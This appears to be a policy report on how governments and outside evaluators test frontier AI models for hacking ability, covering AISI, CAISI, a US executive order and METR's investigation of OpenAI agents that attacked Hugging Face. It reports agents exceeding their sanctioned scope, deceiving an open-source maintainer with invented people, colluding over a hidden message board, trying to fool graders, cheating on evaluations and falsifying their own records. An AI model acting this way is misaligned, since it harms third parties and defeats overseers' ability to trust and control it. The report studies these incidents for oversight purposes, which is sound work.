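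Small improvements in reliability also have a large effect on long tasks. If every step were independent and equally likely to succeed, a model would need a success rate of about 96% per step to finish the whole attack 30% of the time. Raising that rate to about 98% would double the completion rate to 60%. Real steps are not independent, and an agent can often retry one that fails, but the calculation shows why a model can go from never finishing such a range to finishing it regularly without a dramatic change in skill.

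On the expert-level narrow tasks, average pass rates were 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for the earlier GPT-5.4, and 48.6% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview ranked in the opposite order on AISI's other kind of test, but the margins between them on both kinds were too small to mean much. Both did clearly better on the narrow tasks than the other two models.

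These results make it harder to defend the US government's position in June, when an official said that no other model exceeded the bar Mythos had set. The official could still have been right, but anyone defending the claim publicly would have needed to cite harder tests, such as exploit development tests, on which Mythos Preview was well ahead.

### How long a restriction would help

AISI has also measured how quickly freely available models catch up with closed ones. It found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models.

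The gap between closed and open models is as useful as the score to a government considering a restriction. If open models are about six months behind, limiting access to a closed model gives defenders about six months to fix their software before attackers can download something similar. This estimate assumes that open models keep the same pace and that the tests measure the abilities attackers would use.

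In the June dispute, according to press accounts, US officials wanted Anthropic to provide guardrails that nobody could bypass. AISI had already published evidence that even the strongest defences available at the time fell short of that. In February it described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

AISI has also reported findings that point to possible weaknesses in its own methods. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. In April it put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation and one of its human operators, and reconstructed part of the organisation's research history. A model that can do this may also be able to tell when it is being tested.

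### When a government's test reached real people

In late July, AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It ran seven models through the exercise 122 times in total, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who became suspicious and rejected the code. AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, but the institute wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

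| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Based on the table, Mythos 5 appears to have gone out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, but that figure is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so again. A single agent took most of the out-of-bounds actions in one sustained effort. It also left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

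AISI partly blamed its own test design, because the task was hard and, in a number of runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the intended scope. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. In some runs, though, the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went out of bounds. AISI could not determine when the agent understood that its targets were real.

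The software developer Simon Willison wrote that the attacks were "entirely unsurprising" given that AISI had combined open internet access with disabled classifiers. His criticism of the containment is fair, and AISI conceded that it had been too slow to reconsider an arrangement that had been acceptable with weaker models. But the badly contained test still revealed model behavior that AISI had not expected, with agents deceiving real people and leaving help for one another.

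AISI noticed the activity faster than developers noticed some of their own incidents. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI stopped the runs on 28 July, within an hour of an alert about unusual outgoing traffic. OpenAI took a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents and 55 days to document the Medicare breach. But AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody had built a monitor to watch the evaluation as it ran.

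AISI has since promised such monitoring, along with tighter network controls and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It began auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October it reported that it had made security changes but still had work to do.

### An attack that nobody requested

In September AISI published a test of the same kind of behaviour in simulation, where the agents could not reach real targets. AISI compared a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, again with the cyber classifiers off, and counted how often each model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on targets outside the task. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2%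 of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%.

This test measures what a model tends to do, whereas The Last Ones measures what it can do when told to. Both matter to a government, but they call for different remedies. Limiting who can use a model protects against people who would misuse its abilities, but does much less to stop a model that attacks third parties while working for an honest customer or its own developer.

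Even the lower rate is high for a system that people run repeatedly. At 6.3% per run, the chance of at least one attack in ten independent runs is about 48%, and at 29.2% it is about 97%. These figures do not apply directly to ordinary customers, who use the models for different tasks and with classifiers on. The simulation could also have distorted the result, because a model that recognised it might attack more often since nobody could get hurt, or less often since it was probably being monitored.

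### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Fable 5 order, the United States ordered the creation of its own system for testing models' hacking ability. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build it, in consultation with other officials.

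Much of the order concerns other matters: federal cyber defences, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and the prosecution of crimes committed with AI. Its section on frontier models has four main parts:

- **A classified benchmark.** The agencies must develop a secret process for assessing models' advanced cyber capabilities, and share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
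- **A designation.** The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA.
- **Early access.** A developer may give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners.
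- **A limit.** Nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

The order's wording places the 30 days before the model goes to trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, although news reports have often described them as a period before public release. The government could therefore have considerably longer than 30 days before the public gets the model, but only if the developer chooses a staged release.

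The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon would not make a model a covered frontier model. The order does not mention CAISI, which already had testing agreements with developers, and so gives it no defined role in the new system. The Commerce Secretary does have a consultative role, through the director of NIST.

The Congressional Research Service found that the system could miss a danger if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models would also become a target for hackers. The order provides no new money for the work.

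### The framework after August

A White House official told Semafor that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* also reported that officials expected to brief AI companies on it. The framework was likely to resemble evaluations already under way. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cited a Politico report that the framework would apply only to American developers' most capable products and exempt cheaper ones.

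Officials did not plan to publish the framework. On 3 September, Hale (2026) reported that federal agencies were facing a lawsuit amid allegations that the framework could hide corruption, and included criticism from Protect Democracy, an advocacy group. On 9 September, a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups was calling for publication. The framework was still secret on 10 September, and its terms did not require anyone to release test results, according to CBS News (2026).

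Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review, CBS News reported. His statement is the only public sign that a developer has used the review process. Officials have not announced what the review found, how long it took or whether the NSA director designated Astra a covered frontier model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed anything about Astra's release.

In the autumn the administration emphasized checks that companies arrange for themselves more than it had before. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord that commits them to internal controls and outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this as an apparent turn away from the government scrutiny ordered in June. On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, including 31 December for hiring an external auditor,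 according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The administration has not clarified whether the accord will supplement the framework or gradually replace it.

### How much of the testing should be secret?

Some secrecy is easy to defend, because test questions have to stay private to be useful and a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. Semafor's columnist added that early testing gives the US government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private. He doubted that anyone could yet certify a model as safe, so he thought critics were imagining a rigorous hidden procedure that did not exist.

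That last point seems to support publication. If the government's methods are immature, outside experts could help improve them, and the public should know not to treat a completed review as a guarantee.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could protect dangerous details with narrow restrictions while publishing the definition of a covered model and the criteria for judging it. Unless the definition and criteria are public, outsiders can't check whether the evaluators are competent or their assumptions sound. People may suspect that an approved company had political friends or that a rejected one had political enemies. They could already cite the Fable 5 order as an example of the latter.

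A secret threshold could keep developers from training a model to score just below it, but the order weakens this advantage by letting a developer ask the government whether its model is covered. The secrecy then mainly affects smaller competitors, researchers and the public.

Competitors also have a practical complaint. Semafor noted that companies without a briefing might have to decide whether to join a scheme without knowing its terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. That is odd from a security point of view, because testing before release matters most for models whose weights are published. A company that sells access to a model on its own servers can withdraw it after finding a problem, as Anthropic did, but a developer that publishes the weights cannot take back the copies.

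The strongest reasons for secrecy apply to test questions, attack details and intelligence sources, but hardly to the rules for choosing models, the length of reviews, or a short statement of whether a named model has crossed the threshold. UK AISI works with national-security information and still publishes results with run counts and success rates, which suggests that a testing body can do both.

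### CAISI's independence

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. Under its original name, it worked closely with its British counterpart, and the two jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024.

In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In August members of Congress began to ask why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. An Associated Press story of 8 November, carried by ABC News, gives no reason.

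CAISI's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), followed an executive order of 29 September that directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed. The change in its reporting line probably matters more than the new name. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

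Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. A White House in a dispute with a developer might instead want a worse result than the testers found. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, sees a wider move to treat model safety as a national-security matter, which gives the executive more discretion and more reason for secrecy. He argues that this pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

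The opposing argument is that a small centre close to the president could gain prominence and money. The events of June give this argument some support. CAISI had relevant expertise but played only a peripheral part in the Fable 5 decision, so its distance from the White House protected its judgement but left it without influence. OpenAI has also called for more money and support for the centre, though it has its own interest in the matter because CAISI tests its models.

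CAISI's closer political contact would be less worrying if it still published its results, because outsiders could compare its scores with UK AISI's and notice if a finding changed without explanation. An informal reporting line also leaves few written instructions for Congress or a court to examine. Closer contact and unpublished results are therefore riskier together than either would be alone.

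In October, CAISI issued ten voluntary practices, developed with the NSA and CISA, for handling incidents in AI training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices draw on the centre's experience of testing frontier models. The guidance describes what the government thinks developers should do after an incident, but it still gives the public no information about how any particular model performed.

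### The request to limit GPT-5.6

In late June, two weeks after the Fable 5 order, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, while officials were still building the testing framework. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

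OpenAI agreed and began the release on 26 June with about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its own announcement, OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But Altman had told staff that officials were approving access "customer by customer", and he wrote on X that he did not like the government "picking the customers". TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that he had no objection to extensive safety testing.

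The request was legally voluntary, but OpenAI had just watched the government shut down a competitor's product in a day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order against Anthropic, also phoned Altman to warn him against going ahead without approval from more agencies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. The June executive order had ruled out using its testing provisions to create a licensing requirement, but a developer that needs several agencies to approve its customers faces something close to one, without published criteria or a right of appeal.

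No public account of the White House's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 cites a government test. Gold (2026), in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, attributes the request to the model's "advanced capabilities" and reports that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model comparable to Mythos. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand. Officials may have relied on OpenAI's own results, tests by CAISI or the NSA, or some combination. If they relied on OpenAI's results, the restriction was based on an outside report from the developer itself.

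### Has a government test ever led to a restriction?

There is no public evidence that a government's own test has ever led it to restrict a model. The Fable 5 order began with Amazon's finding, and officials have not explained what the NSA did to check it. Anthropic itself decided to limit Mythos Preview in April. UK AISI has no power to restrict a model, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules only since August.

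The tests may still have had an effect. A classified test may have influenced the GPT-5.6 request, and AISI's April results on Mythos Preview may have contributed to the concern in Washington that produced the June executive order. The Decoder reports that independent groups had confirmed some of the risks Anthropic described, and that this drew the government's attention. Testing can also lead a developer to fix a safeguard before release, which the public would rarely hear about.

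In July, AISI stopped its evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. This is the clearest documented case of a restriction following a government test. In the United States, the only government test publicly connected with a restriction is CAISI's examination of Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic mentioned when the government lifted the June order. That test may have helped end the order, which the government had imposed without publishing any test of its own.

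## What can outside evaluators and researchers find, and what holds them back?

What outsiders such as Amazon's researchers can prove about a model depends on what they can see of it.

Evaluators invited by a developer have the most access. The developer can give them a version of the model without safeguards, the model's raw chain of thought (the text in which it reasons before answering) and records of past misbehaviour. The evaluators can then measure capability and safeguards separately, but only within limits the developer has agreed to.

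A researcher with an ordinary account can prove that a customer can get past a safeguard. Showing that the model lacks an ability is much harder, especially if the company changes the model between attempts. Uninvited researchers can also find traces of an incident on the public internet, as they did on the German wiki, but they cannot see what tasks the agents had.

Other companies have money, expertise and sometimes their own models for comparison. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Without such an agreement, a rival has access only to the public product. A company attacked by an AI agent can reconstruct what happened on its own servers but, like Hugging Face in July, may not know whose model was responsible.

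### Six days at OpenAI's offices

After OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, it invited outsiders to find out why the agents had behaved as they did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

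OpenAI gave the team more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on an unauthorised message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including their chains of thought. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, but it could not search OpenAI's systems directly. It also could not run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had cut off access to it.

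The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each had to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string, or "flag". ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents stuck with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They noticed that they all shared one store of software packages and could leave each other messages in its folder names. About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

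Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. Large groups of agents spent days trying to fool this grader. OpenAI was not using one, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flags. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal answers.

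Some agents also learned to falsify their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. All the examples the team found were small, obvious experiments. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary with the same title as the full report, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

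### What METR could not check

On the first visit, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team noted that this left gaps. OpenAI invited it back and eventually supplied a much broader set. The team had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the cheating. If OpenAI had limited the team to the two days first planned, the published account would probably have contained that mistake.

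The records were also far too long for three people to read, so the team delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages. One copy overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. METR did not catch the model lying in the analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

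The agreement with OpenAI excluded several questions that a government would want answered:

- whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern
- how training had produced the behaviour
- how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked
- whether its planned fixes would help.

The question about a pattern became more pressing in November, when California's attorney general filed a lawsuit alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Before its report came out, METR had acknowledged that a full investigation, including root causes, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

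OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought to thirty. METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. One of the noted removals concerns how the main model was trained and used.

METR was also unusually frank about a pressure that did not come from any contract. It worried that its report might deter companies from inviting investigators in future, and it admitted that this worry had influenced judgement calls in the drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. The worry probably had little effect on the counts of agents and messages, but the passages about OpenAI may be somewhat gentler because of it.

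### Two reports on one attack

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood released their joint 91-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The two reports overlap less than one might expect.

OpenAI's technical report is mostly about security. It explains how agents ran code on 41 of the workers (server processes) that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI also admits that on 27 June, in the weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted it to agents scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

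This is probably the most important passage in either report for a government that wants to know whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack. Checking it was outside METR's remit. METR's agreement nominally covered the period from 26 June, but almost every transcript it saw dated from 7 July or later.

METR's report better explains why the agents acted as they did. It quotes their reasoning at length, whereas OpenAI's report includes almost none of it, as *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complained. The two reports also explain the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI wrote that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, while METR found that most of the agents wanted clues about the scoring. Both may be right about different stages, since METR also describes agents seeking a restricted dataset on Hugging Face before the main attack began. The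 difference matters because hiding the answers better might stop an agent that wants to copy them, but would do little to stop one that wants to fool its grader.

A government should not treat the two reports as independent confirmations where they agree. Both teams used records that OpenAI held, and OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify its claims. Hugging Face's records are a better check because they came from another company. In them, the agents' access ends on 13 July, which matches the transcripts METR read.

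### Eleven hours, 71 hours or more than 270

METR had examined GPT-5.6 Sol before the attack, as part of its regular work on new models. It measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR gives the model many tasks of different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is

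p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%.

The difficulty with Sol was deciding what counted as a success. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same software set-up. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

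| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not published |

The highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The upper end of the middle estimate's interval is more than five years. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the long tasks that would have shown where Sol's success rate fell to half, so the estimate of h depended heavily on extending the curve beyond the remaining tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

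None of the three methods is right for every purpose. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure. A government worried about hacking has reason to hesitate before doing the same, because extracting hidden code is a kind of hacking, and scoring it as failure could make a capable model look weaker than it is. But stealing the answer to a two-week task doesn't show that a model could do the work.

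If a law had required a government review of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, OpenAI could have cited METR's standard estimate to argue that Sol was exempt, and a regulator could have cited either of METR's other two estimates to argue that Sol needed a review. The law could specify how to count cheating, but METR also believes that the wording of a task's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Whether a model needed a review could therefore depend on details of the test that legislators are unlikely to have considered.

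METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's own "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well have been sound, but a government using it would have depended partly on the developer's data.

METR conducted the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions or tone, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

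METR was also somewhat reassured by the misbehaviour it had seen and that OpenAI had reported to it. If the company's monitoring caught cheating and concealment, METR reasoned, it would probably catch more serious tendencies too. But an evaluator that sees only the incidents a company has caught cannot tell how many it has missed. On 26 June, the day METR published this, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package store, according to OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI discovered how far they had got only after an outage more than a week later. METR had itself cautioned that a test before release could not establish whether models were learning to evade monitoring, because that required deep access to internal systems.

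### The next invitation

An invited evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result may not be invited back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said evaluators had told her they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. Her account is second-hand, but it fits what METR admitted about its own drafting. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made a similar point to CNBC (2026). Even an unpaid auditor has to consider whether it will lose future work if its report is unfavourable.

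Evaluators can lose their computing resources as well as their access to models. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that researchers who designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence. They treat credits from a provider as only partial control because the provider can withdraw them. By that standard, METR's investigation was quite dependent, since it used OpenAI's premises and data and, for most of the analysis, its model.

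In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter urging companies to let in several evaluation groups and give them full editorial control. Having several groups would help, because if a company dropped one after a critical report, the others would still be evaluating it. It would help less if the company set the same limits for all of them.

### A safe harbour for uninvited researchers

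A researcher who tests a model without the developer's invitation has no relationship with the developer to preserve, but she has less protection than an invited researcher. Developers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, which is what testing them requires. The developer can close her account, and in the United States it may also be able to threaten her with claims for breach of contract or under the laws on computer fraud and on bypassing copyright protection.

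In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue people who do good-faith safety research and follow the rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from claiming the same protection, developers could let an independent body, such as a university, vet researchers in advance, or offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspend.

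The technical half is probably more useful in daily work, because a developer can close an account quickly and easily, while a lawsuit is slow and expensive. It is also harder to run, because an automated system that detects questions about nerve agents cannot distinguish a chemist from a poisoner, so someone has to vet the chemist before she starts. A developer's promise binds only the developer, so it would not stop a prosecutor, or a third party whose data the researcher had exposed, from taking legal action.

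Governments and companies have adopted parts of the idea. The EU's Code of Practice goes furthest. Its signatories promise not to retaliate legally or technically against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided the evaluators meet conditions such as not misusing confidential data. Signatories normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the promise appears in a passage about evaluators who have free access from the company, so it may not cover someone testing a model through an ordinary account.

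In the United States, the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to bring computer-fraud charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not bind companies or clearly cover other safety research, such as testing whether a chatbot will help with a poison. In 2024 the Copyright Office advised against an exemption for research on generative AI, largely because the researchers' problems came from companies' control of their own platforms rather than from the copyright rule. HackerOne, a company that runs flaw-reporting programmes for other firms, published a model safe harbour for AI research in January 2026, but it protects researchers only if the developer adopts it.

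California's governor signed two laws on evaluators in September 2026. One sets standards for organisations that verify AI systems, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Both concern professional evaluators, and a graduate student who finds a jailbreak by chance is unlikely to be one.

### Where to send a flaw

The student also has to decide whom to tell. For decades, software security has had conventions for this. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the maker gets a fixed time to repair it, and a coordinating body helps if the flaw affects several products. AI has no equivalent that all developers use.

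*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI models. Researchers would fill in a standard report giving the model version, the flaw and the steps to reproduce it. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, not only conventional security bugs, and offer researchers a safe harbour. A coordination centre would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

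The shared centre matters because a prompt that defeats one model often defeats others. Under current practice, a researcher who reports a flaw to one developer cannot be sure that its competitors will hear of it, and the developer has little reason to help them. The centre would also let governments learn of flaws without relying on an executive to mention them in a telephone call, as may have happened with Amazon's finding. The main danger is that storing working jailbreaks in one place would make the centre worth attacking.

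A standard report would speed up replication, since it would contain nearly the same information that a government tester needs to repeat a finding. It would not settle how serious the finding was. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for that purpose after the Fable 5 order. It also opened a programme for jailbreak reports that resembles the disclosure programmes Longpre's group wanted, but the programme covers only one company's model and one kind of flaw. The clearinghouse in the June executive order is closer to a coordination centre, but it covers software vulnerabilities.

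### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outsiders often learn what to ask for by talking to a company's employees. In the week before 8 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak said OpenAI had tied the decision to their contact with outside evaluators.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but had given no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really fired for warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni, who had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, said OpenAI had told him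 he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

Wang gave a different account. She said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). She said she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards.

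OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. Its research leaders wrote that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described, as Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports. The company also told reporters that each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the misconduct was not limited to work with an outside evaluator. METR declined to comment.

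The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published its findings, and the three have an obvious interest in how people see their departure. The accounts may also conflict less than they seem. If Korbak told METR something that OpenAI considered off limits, he could have seen this as part of his job even though the company saw it as mishandling information. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would have made that dispute easier to judge.

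The dismissals affect other employees regardless of who is right. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. That had not happened by 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. METR is to examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.

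The terms give assessors less than the "employee-like access" Sam Altman promised in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of groups but concluded that the programme did not meet that commitment. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. But an employee who thinks managers are hiding a problem is unlikely to approach an assessor who has to tell the company first.

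## When is a report enough to act on, and when should a government test first?

A government that receives a report about a model can make two serious mistakes. It can suspend a safe model, which costs the developer revenue and takes a tool away from customers, some of whom may be using it to fix their own software. Or it can leave a dangerous model in use while its testers check the report, and people may get hurt before they finish.

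Doctors face a similar choice when a patient might have a serious disease and the treatment is itself harmful. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets out when to treat, when to test and when to do neither. Its method can be applied to AI models with little change.

### The threshold for acting

Let p be the probability that the model has a serious flaw, given what the government knows so far. A jailbreak that works but gives attackers nothing new does not count as serious. Let C be the harm a needless suspension causes, and H the harm a justified suspension prevents, minus the harm it causes.

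If the government suspends the model, it makes a mistake only when the model is sound, so the expected loss is (1 − p)C. If it does nothing, it makes a mistake only when the model is flawed, so the expected loss is pH. Suspending is cheaper when

(1 − p)C < pH

Adding pC to both sides gives C < p(C + H), so the government should act when p is above

p* = C/(C + H)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If the harm is three times as bad as a needless suspension, the threshold falls to 25%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

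Claims about H need evidence as much as claims about p do, because otherwise an official could justify almost any suspension by imagining a large enough catastrophe. At a threshold of 1%, a government that thought one model in twenty was seriously flawed would have to suspend every model on the market before anyone had reported a problem.

### A worked example

Nobody has measured the real numbers, so these are illustrative. Suppose that 5% of models have a serious flaw, that a report appears for 80% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones, and that H = 3C.

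Out of 1,000 models, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound. Reports appear for 40 of the flawed models and 95 of the sound ones, 135 in all. The probability that a reported model is flawed is 40/135, or about 30%. That is above the 25% threshold, so suspending a reported model is better than doing nothing, even though most reports are false alarms.

If the government can also run a free test that catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, it would catch 36 of the 40 flawed models and miss 4. It would also wrongly flag an average of 4.75 of the 95 sound models.

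| Response to the 135 reports | Loss from flawed models | Loss from sound models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 40 × 3C = 120C | 0 | 120C |
| Suspend every reported model | 0 | 95C | 95C |
| Test first, if no harm occurs during the test | 4 × 3C = 12C | 4.75C | 16.75C |

The last row assumes an instant test. If a share d of the preventable harm falls while the test is running, the government also loses that share on the 36 flawed models it eventually catches. This adds 36 × 3C × d, or 108dC. Testing first is then cheaper than suspending at once when

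16.75 + 108d < 95

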